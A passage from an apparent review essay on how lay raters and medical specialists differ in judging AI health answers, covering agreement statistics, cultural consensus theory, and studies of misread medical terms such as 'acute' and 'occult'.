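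Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compare each kappa with the one that experts reach among themselves on the same question. This is more useful than translating kappa into words, as researchers often do when they call anything above 0.6 "substantial". Kumar and colleagues regard such labels as arbitrary.

### Alpha, the intraclass correlation and negative values

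Cohen's kappa is for two raters. For larger groups in which not everybody sees every answer, Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend Krippendorff's alpha. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from the full set would differ. If the labels are scores, the researcher can also count a 1 against a 5 as a worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5. When the labels are plain categories and none are missing, alpha and kappa differ only in how they correct for chance, as *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) explains, and they converge as the number of labels grows. In the example, both are 0.14.

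The intraclass correlation estimates what share of the variation in numerical scores comes from differences between the answers, rather than from differences between raters or random error. Its different versions can give quite different results. Suppose a specialist scores four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a lay rater scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The version for consistency is 1, because both raters put the answers in the same order with the same gaps. The version for absolute agreement is 0.77, because the lay rater always scores one point higher. That difference doesn't matter if a company only wants to know which answer is better, but it does if the company approves every answer that scores 4 or more.

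All three measures can fall below zero, meaning that the raters agreed less than chance would predict. *Global MMLU* (2024) describes an alpha of −1 as the value for raters who give opposite ratings. A value just below zero may result from a small sample, and specialists can produce negative values too, as psychiatrists have. A strongly negative value suggests a systematic cause. For example, one rater may have read the scale backwards, or lay raters may reward a reassuring tone that physicians mark down.

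### Why agreement doesn't settle the question

Low agreement, as measured by kappa, can come from the mix of safe and unsafe answers alone. Suppose a rater catches 80% of the answers that a specialist calls unsafe and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. If 200 of 1,000 answers are unsafe, her kappa is 0.65. If only 20 are unsafe, it drops to 0.21, even though she applies "unsafe" exactly as before.

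The task itself can also produce disagreement. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists three broad causes: faults in the design of the task, ambiguity in the text, and differences in the raters' perspectives. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which the wording of the task changed the labels. Some people judged whether an outfit matched a description, and others judged whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. The second group was less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than the first was to say that it matched the description. Raters might likewise call fewer answers "unsafe" if they think the label will get an answer deleted, even if they mean the same thing by the word.

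Kappa can be low even between experts who presumably share a vocabulary. Kumar and colleagues asked three communication experts to rate supportive replies in 200 conversations. The median kappa between experts was 0.77 on how much practical advice a reply gave, but 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's experiences. Kumar and colleagues attribute the lower kappas to unclear definitions and to questions that make raters guess at intentions they can't see in a transcript.

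Sometimes raters have different concepts. Fleisig and colleagues cite Venezuelan workers who seemed to make errors in labelling images. The Spanish translations of some English words referred to slightly different sets of objects, so the workers' labels were correct for the Spanish words. In an agreement statistic, this would have looked the same as carelessness.

High agreement is not conclusive either. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a project at the University of California, Los Angeles, that sorted television programmes into categories of violence. The researchers concentrated on getting their coders to agree, and they succeeded, but the resulting classification put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The coders shared a concept of violence that probably not many viewers held. A company that trains its lay raters until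 they all agree likewise risks giving them a concept that not many other lay people share.

Raters may also agree on how to apply a word without distinguishing it from related words. Kumar and colleagues' experts answered nine questions about some of the replies, including whether the reader would feel "understood", "validated" and "accepted". Their scores on eight of the nine overlapped so heavily that the researchers doubted whether the separate questions were worth asking. If lay raters' scores for "safe" and "correct" overlapped like this and physicians' scores didn't, that would be better evidence that the groups' concepts differ than a low kappa on either word.

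An obvious next step is to read the answers that people disagreed about. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) does this with ratings of how culturally appropriate AI responses were for Arabic speakers. Each of the 50 most disputed responses received both the lowest and the highest possible score from native speakers. For selected cases, the paper gives a main reason for the split, but these reasons are the researchers' own interpretation, and a rater might have given a different one.

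### Asking, sorting and varying the case

The most direct method is to ask people what a word means. This works well for technical terms. If a rater defines "acute" as "serious", the researcher can tell that the rater probably doesn't mean what a doctor means by it. Definitions are less useful for everyday words. Kraus and Kroll point out that most people understand some concepts perfectly well but can't define them precisely, and they compare these to the legal test for obscenity, "I know it when I see it". A clumsy definition of "harmful" is therefore weak evidence that a rater misunderstands the word. A neat definition may also be weak evidence of understanding, since a person can memorise one and still sort cases badly.

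Asking for a paraphrase avoids some of this. The researcher shows the rater the sentence about acute bronchitis and asks her to explain it to a friend who hasn't seen it. If she says the woman has a dangerous chest infection, she has probably misread "acute", but not if she says the illness came on quickly. The researcher learns which sense she gave the word in that sentence without asking her to define it.

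Similarity tasks can show how people understand words without asking them to explain. Participants sort cards into piles or rate how alike two words are, and multidimensional scaling turns their judgements into a map on which similar words lie close together. Lay people might put "acute" near "severe", while physicians put it near "sudden". *Comprehending Adverbs of Doubt and Certainty in Health Communication* used this technique on words that express how certain a medical claim is, and found that participants largely agreed on which words were similar. The study excluded the eight people whose judgements differed most from the rest before computing the group's average. This is reasonable if the aim is to find the common meaning, but a researcher looking for a minority who understand the words differently would need their data.

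Another approach is to vary a case one feature at a time. For "acute", the researcher could describe an illness of fixed severity and vary its onset from an hour to six months, then fix the onset and vary the severity. If severity changes lay people's answers but not physicians', it is part of how lay people apply the word. The same method can locate a threshold for "safe". The researcher states the chance that a cough is pneumonia, raises it from one in a thousand to one in ten, and notes where each person stops calling it safe to stay at home. Because everyone is given the figure, the result doesn't depend on who knows how common pneumonia is. The weakness is that the researcher has to guess in advance which features matter.

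Think-aloud interviews, in which a rater says what she is thinking as she reads and labels an answer, can help show why she chose a label. Of these methods, only this one is likely to reveal when a rater chooses the same label as a physician for a reason the physician would reject. The interviews are slow, though, and people aren't always right about what influenced them.

### Differential item functioning

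Designers of exams have long had to ask whether a question is harder for one group than another for reasons unrelated to ability. They call this differential item functioning. A question is free of it when people of equal ability have the same chance of answering correctly, whichever group they belong to:

P(correct | ability, group) = P(correct | ability)

A test of whether a question functions differently in two groups has to compare people who do equally well on the rest of the test. Otherwise, one group may score lower on the question simply because it knows less.

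The Rasch model is a common way to model this. It gives each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)). Suppose a true-or-false statement that an acute illness is always serious has a difficulty of −1 for nurses and 1.5 for lay people. A nurse with an ability of 1 would answer correctly 88% of the time, and a lay person with the same ability 38% of the time. They did equally well on everything else about chest illnesses, so the gap suggests that something particular to this question, likely the word "acute", caused the difference.

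A question that stood out would still only be suspect, because the lay person might have missed a fact that the other questions didn't cover. And if nearly every question contained a term that lay people misread, their measured ability would be low overall and no single question would stand out. The example uses nurses because few lay people may know enough to be matched to physicians.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) applies Rasch's approach to the evaluation of language models, and cites an earlier study of how annotators' identities affected labels in a hate speech dataset. But raters of AI answers, unlike people taking an exam, usually can't be scored against an agreed list of correct answers. Models can instead estimate raters' ability from the pattern of labels, though *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) warns that this may misjudge annotators who hold valid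 minority views. For example, a physician could look like a poor rater if most of the raters were lay people.

### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists face the same difficulty because they often don't know the right answers to the questions they study. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed a way to estimate both the answers and how much each person knows. They assume that people who know a subject agree about it. Tennis players, for instance, would give more similar answers to questions about tennis than people who don't play.

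The model gives each person a competence D, the probability that she knows the answer to a question. If she doesn't know, she guesses among the L possible answers. Two people, i and j, give matching answers if both know, if one knows and the other guesses correctly, or if both guess the same thing. Adding up these possibilities gives:

P(match) = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) / L

The researcher can observe how often the two match. Writing M for that proportion and rearranging gives:

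DᵢDⱼ = (LM − 1) / (L − 1)

For true-or-false questions, the product of two people's competences is 2M − 1, where M is the proportion of questions on which their answers match. If they match on 85% of the questions, the product is 0.70. A researcher can't tell from one pair what each person's competence is, but three people make three pairs, which is enough to solve for all three competences. The researcher then works out the most probable answer key, the full list of correct answers, giving more weight to the answers of more competent people.

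Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who had answered 40 general-knowledge questions with known answers. The competences they inferred only from matches between the students' answers correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores. The inferred key was wrong on only one question, which stated that the star of the film *Spartacus* had the surname Burton. The star was Kirk Douglas, but most of the students thought the statement was true. The model assumes that people who don't know an answer guess independently, so when most of them share a misconception, the inferred key marks it as correct.

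The model also assumes that a single answer key applies to everyone, which can be tested. The researcher puts the corrected matches for all the pairs into a grid and uses factor analysis to find how many underlying patterns explain them. Each pattern's eigenvalue measures how much it explains. If everyone shares a key, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the second. For the students, they were 13.95 and 2.71. By convention, according to *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews*, a ratio below three to one suggests that the group has more than one "correct" definition. Negative competences are another warning sign, which *Physician professionalism* interprets as evidence of more than one subgroup.

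The convention is rather lenient. Suppose ten lay raters all give the same true-or-false answers, and ten physicians also agree with one another, but the two groups differ on a quarter of the questions. The corrected match is 1 within each group and 0.5 between them. The eigenvalues are 15 and 5 and everyone's competence is positive, so the twenty people just pass as sharing one answer key. Yet a company would be unlikely to accept lay raters who differed from physicians on a quarter of its medical answers.

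The formula can also overstate agreement when one label is much more common than the other, because it assumes that people guess each answer equally often. It gives 0.5 for the 75% agreement in the invented table, while kappa is 0.14. Romney and colleagues' test was almost evenly split, with 19 true statements and 21 false ones.

According to *Cultural consensus theory*, the full model only takes categorical answers, but an informal version makes fewer assumptions. With scores or rankings, researchers replace the matches with correlations. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used this version to compare language models with people from ten countries on questions about values. They note that the theory has rarely been used in machine learning so far, and that high competence means closeness to the majority's answers and shouldn't be taken as better knowledge. Pooling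 200 lay raters with ten physicians would mostly measure how well the physicians understood lay opinion, so the groups have to be analysed separately as well as together.

### Physicians and lay women on breast cancer

Chavez, Hubbell and colleagues (1995), in *Understanding Knowledge and Attitudes About Breast Cancer*, analysed physicians and lay people both ways. In Orange County, California, they interviewed 30 primary care physicians and four groups of women without college degrees: immigrants from El Salvador, immigrants from Mexico, Chicanas (US-born women of Mexican descent) and Anglo-Americans. They first asked people to list everything that could cause breast cancer or raise the risk of it. They then took the ten most common items from each group, which left 29 after removing duplicates. The 30 physicians and 111 of the women ranked these items, printed on cards, by importance.

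*Structure and Meaning in Models of Breast and Cervical Cancer Risk Factors* (1995), a longer account of the same interviews, gives the groups' rankings of the 29 risk factors, with 1 as the most important.

| Risk factor | Mexican immigrants | Salvadoran immigrants | Chicanas | Anglo women | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blows to the breast | 1 | 2 | 3 | 20 | 26 |
| Lack of medical attention | 2 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
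| Family history | 7 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chemicals in food | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 14 |
| Getting older | 25 | 19 | 15 | 13 | 2 |

Across all five groups, the first eigenvalue was only 1.2 times the second, so there was no common answer key. The physicians alone had a ratio of 8.8, by far the strongest consensus. The three Latina groups together had a ratio of 3.4, so the women largely agreed with one another about what mattered, and their views weren't random mistakes about medicine. The physicians' rankings had a slight negative correlation with those of the Mexican immigrants (−0.13) and a larger one with those of the Salvadoran immigrants (−0.35).

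Physicians and Anglo women together reached a ratio of exactly 3.0, and Chavez and colleagues conclude that they shared a broad biomedical model. Yet the physicians ranked getting older second and the Anglo women ranked it thirteenth, so groups can meet the threshold despite large differences. The longer account describes the Anglo women's views as a "lay biomedical model", which combined medical risk factors with worries about pollution and food.

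The immigrants appear to have had the same concept of breast cancer as physicians. A woman who says that a blow to the breast can cause it seems to be talking about the disease her doctor treats and disagreeing with her doctor about its causes. Evidence about causes might change her mind. The difference over lack of medical attention seems to come from the word "risk". Physicians regard check-ups as a way of catching cancer early, so they don't count missing them as a risk factor for getting it. The Latina women didn't distinguish between the risk of getting cancer and the risk of finding it late. One Chicana explained that without yearly check-ups you would never know whether a cancer had started, which no physician would dispute. She seems to have used "risk" for anything that makes cancer more dangerous to a woman. The rankings combine this difference in the use of a word with the disagreement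 about facts, and only the interviews make it possible to separate them.

The groups also differed in more than medical training. The Mexican immigrants had on average six years of schooling, many of the women had little access to health care, and all the lay participants were women, while 18 of the 30 physicians were men. Physicians and lay people also sometimes agree. *The role of explanatory models of breast cancer in breast cancer prevention* cites studies by Baer and colleagues in Mexico and the United States in which the two groups shared one model of AIDS and one of the common cold.

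### A test that separates the causes

To find out why a lay rater and a specialist disagree, a researcher can change what the lay rater knows and see whether her label changes. The lay rater first labels an answer as she normally would. She labels it again after reading the relevant facts, such as how often a four-day cough turns out to be pneumonia, and a third time after reading the specialist's definition of the disputed word. Specialists label the same answers independently.

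| After the facts | After the definition | Likely cause of the original disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Label changes to the specialist's | Stays there | She lacked a fact |
| No change | Label changes to the specialist's | She applied the word differently |
| No change | No change | She has a different standard, or didn't accept or take in what she read |
| Label changes to the specialist's | Changes back | She is unsure or inattentive, or the two texts pull in different directions |

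People change some of their labels even when they learn nothing new, so a comparison group should label the answers three times without any extra information. Suppose the main group starts out disagreeing with the specialists on 25 of 100 answers, then on 14 after getting the facts and 6 after getting the definitions. In the comparison group, the number goes from 25 to 22 to 21. Subtracting the comparison group's changes, the facts resolved about eight disagreements and the definitions about seven. The six that remain in the main group are the best candidates for a difference in standards.

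Some raters should get the definition before the facts, because the two can be hard to separate, as in the doctor's remark to Burge's patient about arthritis. If the order makes a large difference, the researcher shouldn't rely heavily on the division between meaning and fact for that word. It also helps to define the technical terms in the answer separately from the word in the question. Otherwise, when a rater changes her label from "unsafe" to "safe", the researcher may not be able to tell whether she learned what "acute" means or what the company means by "safe".

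The texts must not reveal which label the specialists chose. About half the students in Braisby's experiment followed the chemists' opinion every time, and if a rater merely copies a physician, we don't learn why the two disagreed before. Raters may also not read the texts at all. Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that crowdworkers on small tasks tend to skip complicated guidelines. Asking raters to sort a few new examples using the definition would show whether they had understood it.

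The last step shows less with "safe" than with "bronchitis". Suppose a lay rater calls an answer safe, then changes her label after reading that a one-in-fifty risk of missing pneumonia counts as unsafe. She was using a different threshold, but she may have changed her label only to follow the instruction, and may still think the stated threshold is too strict. The researcher can ask her afterwards which definition she would choose for advice given to the public.

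There is evidence that the individual steps can change labels. Fleisig and colleagues report that detailed instructions increased agreement among people judging machine translations, and that information about an author's probable race changed people's judgements of hate speech. None of the studies described so far took the same lay raters through all three steps with AI answers, although other studies may have. In *ClinAlign*, physicians relabelled pairs of medical answers that ordinary users had already judged, which resembles the first step, but the users never saw the pairs again with the facts or the definitions added.

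## Lay and clinical readings of medical terms and medical AI answers

The easiest part of such a test is asking lay people what the words mean, which researchers have done since at least 1970. Most of them wanted to help doctors talk to patients, but their findings are still relevant to ratings of AI answers, because someone who misreads a sentence from her doctor will presumably misread the same sentence from a model.

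### Unknown words and familiar words

*Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases* (Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 215 adults at the 2021 Minnesota State Fair. None had medical or nursing training, and about two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree. They interpreted 13 phrases that clinicians say to patients or write in their notes. For some phrases they picked from a list of answers, such as good news, bad news or unsure, and for others they wrote the meaning in their own words. Some participants read the phrases and others heard an actor say them, but this made little difference. The table gives twelve of the phrases.

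| Phrase | What the clinician means | Understood correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer screening results are "negative" | No sign of cancer | 96% |
| "Your blood culture was negative" | No infection in the blood | 87% |
| "Your chest x-ray was unremarkable" | Nothing abnormal | 80% |
| "Your tumor is progressing" | The cancer is getting worse | 79% |
| "Nothing by mouth after 4 pm" | Don't eat or drink | 75% |
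| "Your nodes are positive" | The cancer has spread | 67% |
| "Neuro exam is grossly intact" | Broadly normal | 41% |
| "Bugs in your urine" | A urinary tract infection | 29% |
| X-ray findings were "quite impressive" | Generally bad news | 21% |
| "NPO at 8 am" | Nothing by mouth | 11% |
| "Have you been febrile?" | Have you had a fever? | 9% |
| "An occult infection" | A hidden infection | 2% |

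The percentages can't be used to rank the phrases by difficulty, because the question formats differed. Someone who guesses has a fair chance of picking "bad news" correctly but almost none of writing "hidden" in an empty box, and most of the phrases at the bottom of the table required a written answer. Gotlieb and colleagues also counted "don't know" as incorrect, so the third of the sample who missed the meaning of "your nodes are positive" did not necessarily all think it was good news.

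Almost none of the participants understood "febrile" or "occult", though probably for different reasons. Most people never use "febrile". They do know "occult", but in its supernatural sense, and more participants thought an occult infection involved a curse than knew it was a hidden one. "Impressive", "positive" and "progressing" are even more familiar, and their everyday meanings make bad news sound good.

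*The TouCAN Codebook*, a set of labels for classifying misunderstandings between doctors and patients, has separate labels for highly specialised terms with no everyday equivalent and for everyday words that have a different or specialised meaning in medicine. In the doctor-patient exchanges that the codebook draws on, the speakers always resolved their misunderstandings over specialised terms.

A lay rater who sees "NPO" in an answer knows that she doesn't understand it. She may look it up, skip the question or mark the answer as unclear, which would be a fair verdict on an answer meant for the public. But if she reads that a tumour is progressing, the sentence makes sense to her, and she may record a wrong label that neither she nor the company suspects.

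Plainer wording helps a lot with unknown terms. Seven times as many of the fairgoers understood "nothing by mouth" as understood "NPO", although a quarter still didn't understand it. *Effect of Expansion of Abbreviations and Acronyms on Patient Comprehension* reports a trial in which spelling out ten medical abbreviations raised comprehension from 62% to 95%. Spelling out "MI" helped little, since many people who don't recognise that abbreviation for a heart attack don't recognise "myocardial infarction" either. A word like "impressive" can't be spelled out, so the writer first has to notice that she is using it in a clinical sense, and Gotlieb and colleagues suspect that clinicians often don't.

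The contrast between familiar and technical words isn't perfectly sharp. Gotlieb and colleagues asked people after each question how confident they were, and the more confident answers were generally more likely to be correct. Some people who misread a familiar word may therefore have had doubts, though an ordinary label wouldn't record them. People can also be wrong about which technical words they know. According to *Effect of a Clear Communication Training on Medical Residents’ Use of Jargon*, patients often poorly understand terms such as "fracture" and "benign" even when they say the terms are familiar.

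A company can't rely on better-educated raters to avoid these misunderstandings. Education made a significant difference to how well people understood only two of the 13 phrases, "nothing by mouth" and "unremarkable". With 215 people, the survey could have missed smaller effects, but many respondents with degrees still didn't know what an occult infection is.

Misunderstandings of medical terms may become less common over time. In a 2001 British survey that Gotlieb and colleagues cite, 52% of 105 adults knew that a progressing tumour was bad news and 43% understood "positive" nodes. Both figures were about 25 percentage points higher in a Minnesota survey twenty years later. Gotlieb and colleagues think pandemic testing may have taught people the medical senses of "positive" and "negative", although the surveys also took place in different countries.

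### Comparing lay people with doctors

Gotlieb and colleagues decided themselves what each phrase meant and didn't give clinicians the survey. In 1970, C. M. Boyle had given multiple-choice questionnaires to both hospital outpatients and doctors. In one, respondents had to choose the correct outline of the body from four that each showed the same organ in a different place. *How accurate is patients' anatomical knowledge* reports that the public located eight organs correctly only about half the time, and did poorly compared with the doctors.

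In *General population's knowledge about the anatomical locations of organs and medical terms* (2021), Harendza, Münter and colleagues put most of Boyle's questions to 537 people on the streets of Hamburg in 2017. The Hamburg group did significantly better than Boyle's Glasgow patients on four of the eight organs. They did better on only two of the seven medical terms, "jaundice" and "diarrhoea", and not on "arthritis" or "bronchitis". Because the two studies were done in different countries and languages, the comparison is weak evidence about what fifty years of health education achieved.

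The two questionnaires probably measure different things. Someone who thinks his liver is on the left still means his liver when he complains about it, so the outlines test his knowledge of anatomy. The definitions are closer to a test of what people mean by a word. This reading fits one of the Hamburg results, that people whose first language was German did better than the others on the definitions but not significantly better on the organs.

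Physicians sometimes misunderstand medical terms too. *Pictograms to Provide a Better Understanding of Gastroesophageal Reflux Symptoms* compares how 58 physicians, 34 healthy people without medical education and 45 patients with reflux disease in China understood the terms for four symptoms. 59% of the healthy lay people, 86% of the physicians and all of the patients understood "regurgitation" correctly. All 28 physicians who specialised in digestive diseases understood the term, but only 22 of the other 30 did. The groups are small, but a company that hires physicians without regard to their field may get raters who share some lay misunderstandings.

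It makes sense that the reflux patients did best, since they have the symptoms in question and doctors have presumably asked them about those symptoms by name. But a study of back pain found that being a patient doesn't always help this much.

### "Acute" and "chronic"

For *Divided by a lack of common language?*, Barker, Reid and Minns Lowe (2009) held discussion groups in the West Midlands of England. There were five groups of seven lay people, and separate groups of general practitioners, chiropractors, osteopaths and physiotherapists. The moderator presented terms one at a time, aloud and on cards, and asked what each meant and what other people might take it to mean.

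The clinicians used "acute" for pain that had started recently. Lay people usually took it to mean severe, sharp or confined to one spot, and one gave appendicitis as an example of pain in a single place. Some thought acute pain was milder than chronic pain. Only a minority, all of whom had had back pain, thought "acute" meant recent or current. Lay people knew the word "chronic" better, but most of them also thought it meant very severe. One person defined it as "couple of steps from a wheelchair". Others understood it as long-term or constant.

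Many lay people share the mistake of the rater who took "acute bronchitis" for a serious illness, but they don't all misread "acute" in the same way. Suppose an answer says that a cough is acute and not chronic. A rater who thinks "acute" means severe may be alarmed, while one who thinks chronic illness is worse may be reassured. Their errors would partly cancel out in a majority vote. An answer that only called the cough "chronic" would be a bigger problem, because most lay people in these groups would have read it as severe.

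Barker and colleagues concluded that familiarity with a term didn't guarantee understanding. People who had seen a professional about their backs understood a few specific terms better, but otherwise had much the same misconceptions as everyone else. In every lay group, at least one person tried to define the unfamiliar terms, usually by guessing. Most lay people associated "neurological involvement" with the brain, and one person guessed "Death within six months".

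The clinicians knew that patients misread "acute" and "chronic". They generally avoided saying either word to patients, though some wrote them in their notes. This complicates the case of the woman with the cough, because a physician who expects a lay reader to misunderstand "acute bronchitis" might also prefer the answer that says "a chest cold".

Studies like these isolate misreadings of technical terms better than any study of ratings, because researchers ask participants about the words directly. But they may exaggerate the problem. Barker and colleagues presented terms without a surrounding sentence, whereas a full answer often makes the meaning clear, for instance by adding that the illness usually passes in a few weeks. People in a discussion can also adopt each other's mistakes. Vocabulary studies also don't show how often a misread term changes a label, since a rater may misunderstand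 a word in both answers and still choose the better one.

### Lay ratings of more and less accurate answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether lay people's ratings depend on how accurate an answer is. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer medical questions, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". An answer counted as highly accurate if nobody said "No" and at most two said "Maybe". It counted as low in accuracy if most of the four said "Maybe" or "No".

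The researchers then chose 30 answers of each kind and 30 by doctors, and ran three experiments with about 100 lay people each. In one experiment, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who wrote them. They said whether each answer was valid and scored it from 1 to 5 on the other questions.

| Lay rating | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
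| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Understood the answer | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

Lay people rejected 13% of the less accurate AI answers and 5% of the more accurate ones, so accuracy may have had some effect. But a company that relied on their judgment would have approved 87% of the answers that physicians doubted. On validity, trust and completeness, Shekar and colleagues report a significant difference only between the highly accurate AI answers and the doctors' answers.

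The doctors' answers may have scored low mostly because of how they were written, not because of their medical content. Lay people said they understood the doctors' answers less well, and some of the answers look hastily typed. One doctor misspelled several words while advising a football player on taping his fingers. Comparing the two sets of AI answers is fairer, because the same model wrote both and people found them about equally easy to follow.

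The physicians' doubts were also milder than the paper's title suggests. Three votes of "Maybe" and one of "Yes" were enough to put an answer in the low-accuracy set, so a lay person who called such an answer valid hadn't clearly contradicted any of them. Knowing the source seems to have affected the physicians too. Three of the original four later rated the doctors' answers as well, and when they knew which answers came from AI, they rated those lower for accuracy and completeness. Six other physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference. The original four seem to have known that AI wrote the answers they sorted, so they may have doubted some that they would otherwise have accepted.

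One question shows why it is hard to tell what misled the lay raters. Someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the condition usually comes from a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. The model's answer was that surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. A lay rater could accept that answer because she doesn't know how doctors treat the condition, or because she takes "emphysema" to mean the lung disease, which surgeons do sometimes treat this way.

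A third rater might know that the reply was doubtful and still call it valid, if she took "valid" to mean sensible, relevant and suitably cautious. The physicians had judged whether the answers were "accurate", and the two words may not mean the same thing to everyone. The experiment measures how closely lay labels match physicians' judgements of accuracy, but it can't show whether a lay rater who disagreed had misread a term, lacked a fact or applied a different standard.

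In another experiment, people read at the start that the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor with AI's help. The "doctor" label made them trust the accurate AI answers more, but not the less accurate ones. Perhaps they could tell the two sets apart a little, but a single result among many comparisons is weak evidence.

GPT-3 is long out of date, and current models make far fewer obvious mistakes. But a lay person who didn't know how to interpret air under the skin in an old model's answer would have the same difficulty with a new one.

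### Specialists, lay people and a machine judge

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, had people choose between two answers instead of scoring one at a time. They wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, answer them. Ten dietitians chose the better answers for diet, and ten clinical psychologists did so for mental health. GPT-4 judged the same pairs of answers as an LLM judge, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to act as an expert in the field. They also recruited ten lay people for each subject through Prolific.

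| Who agreed on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Specialists with the LLM judge | 64% | 60% |
| Specialists with the judge acting as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay people with the LLM judge | 80% | 80% |
| Lay people with the judge acting as an expert | 76% | 76% |

Lay people agreed with the AI more often than specialists did, and more often than specialists agreed with one another. Szymanski and colleagues suspect this is because developers train models largely on lay preferences, but didn't test this.

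The results don't include how often lay people and specialists agreed with each other, which is the most important figure here. Because there were only two answers to choose from, we can calculate limits for it from how often each group differed from the judge. In dietetics, lay people differed from the judge on 20% of choices and dietitians on 36%. If the lay people's differences all fell on the same choices as the dietitians', the two groups would disagree on 16% of choices. If the differences never coincided, they would disagree on 56%. Agreement between a lay person and a dietitian is therefore between 44% and 84%. For psychologists, the range is 40% to 80%.

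Two dietitians agreed 75% of the time, which is well inside that range, so the study doesn't show whether dietitians agree less often with lay people than with each other. *ClinAlign* measured this directly for Chatbot Arena users and physicians, and the gap was six to ten percentage points.

The specialists also gave written reasons for their preferences, which show that they and the LLM judge used "clear" differently. The LLM judge tended to call detailed answers clear, while the dietitians and psychologists wanted short answers in simple language. On which of two answers was clearer, the ordinary LLM judge agreed with the psychologists 70% of the time, but the LLM judge acting as an expert agreed with them only 40% of the time. These percentages are based on few comparisons. Lay people only said which answer was better overall, so we don't know whose sense of "clear" they share.

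Some of the psychologists' reasons were about how an answer might affect the reader. One preferred a brief answer because too much information might worry someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Another called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had from a couple of vague symptoms. A lay rater might well consider a likely diagnosis the most helpful part of such an answer. If so, the two would be disagreeing about whether an early guess is good for people.

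### What each group would check

Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, but lay people can write criteria too, and comparing the two groups' criteria is a fairly direct way to compare their ideas of a good answer. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, compared expert and lay criteria in nutrition and mathematics teaching. For nutrition, they interviewed five dietitians and five lay people who had received professional advice on their diet. Everyone read three requests to an AI assistant, about breakfast cereals, Crohn's disease and losing weight, and wrote criteria for a good reply. They then read three AI replies to each request and revised or added to their criteria. Five language models went through the same steps.

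The researchers sorted the criteria by subject and averaged the number in each group. In the table, the first figure is for criteria written before reading the replies, and the second is for those written or revised afterwards.

| Subject of the criteria | Dietitians | Lay people | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the diet | 1.2, then 2.0 | none | 1.2, then 0.2 |
| Correct allergens | 1.6, then 0.4 | 0.4, then 0.6 | 1.0, then 0.6 |
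| Follow-up questions for the user | 2.6, then 0.6 | none, then 0.4 | none |
| Being understandable | none, then 4.2 | 0.6, then 1.8 | 1.2, then 0.4 |
| Visual layout | none, then 1.4 | 1.8, then 1.6 | 0.4, then 0.2 |

The lay people wrote no criteria about diet safety. For the weight-loss request, one dietitian wanted replies to leave out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, while a lay person wanted examples of foods high in protein and low in sugar. If a reply described a ketogenic diet along with several others, a lay rater might find it more complete, while the dietitian might find it less safe.

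Missing knowledge explains part of this. A lay person can't object to a ketogenic diet if he has never heard that it might be harmful. But he can write that a reply shouldn't recommend a dangerous diet without knowing which diets are dangerous, and the models wrote criteria that general. The lay people may not have thought of danger, or they may have taken safety for granted. The researchers could have found out which by showing them the dietitians' criteria.

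Szymanski and colleagues conclude that lay people care more than specialists about whether an answer is easy to understand. In nutrition, the counts of criteria support this for layout, but not for understandability as a whole. The dietitians started with no criteria about understandability, but after reading the replies they wrote more than the lay people did. One dietitian wanted replies to avoid the term "glycemic index", which a model had proposed including. In mathematics teaching, lay people wrote more criteria about understandability than the teachers did.

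The dietitians also attached exact meanings to ordinary words. One wanted replies to call a food's added sugar "high", not "likely high", whenever a portion contained more than 20% of the recommended daily limit. A lay rater who judged "high" by taste, or by comparison with other cereals, could mark a correct statement as wrong. The word is familiar, and nothing in the sentence would suggest that it had a cut-off.

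Of the studies described here, this one is the most informative about differences in standards, because people stated in advance what they would look for. It doesn't show how those standards affect labels, because nobody scored the replies with their own criteria or with another group's. Two quite different lists of criteria might have led to the same choices. The groups were tiny, and lay people who have consulted a dietitian probably know more about diet than the average crowdworker.

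The three groups' criteria also became more alike after they saw the AI replies, partly because all three began to ask for features the replies already had, such as bulleted lists. Raters who usually see only finished answers may come to share criteria picked up from the model's answers.

### When everything the rater needs is on the page

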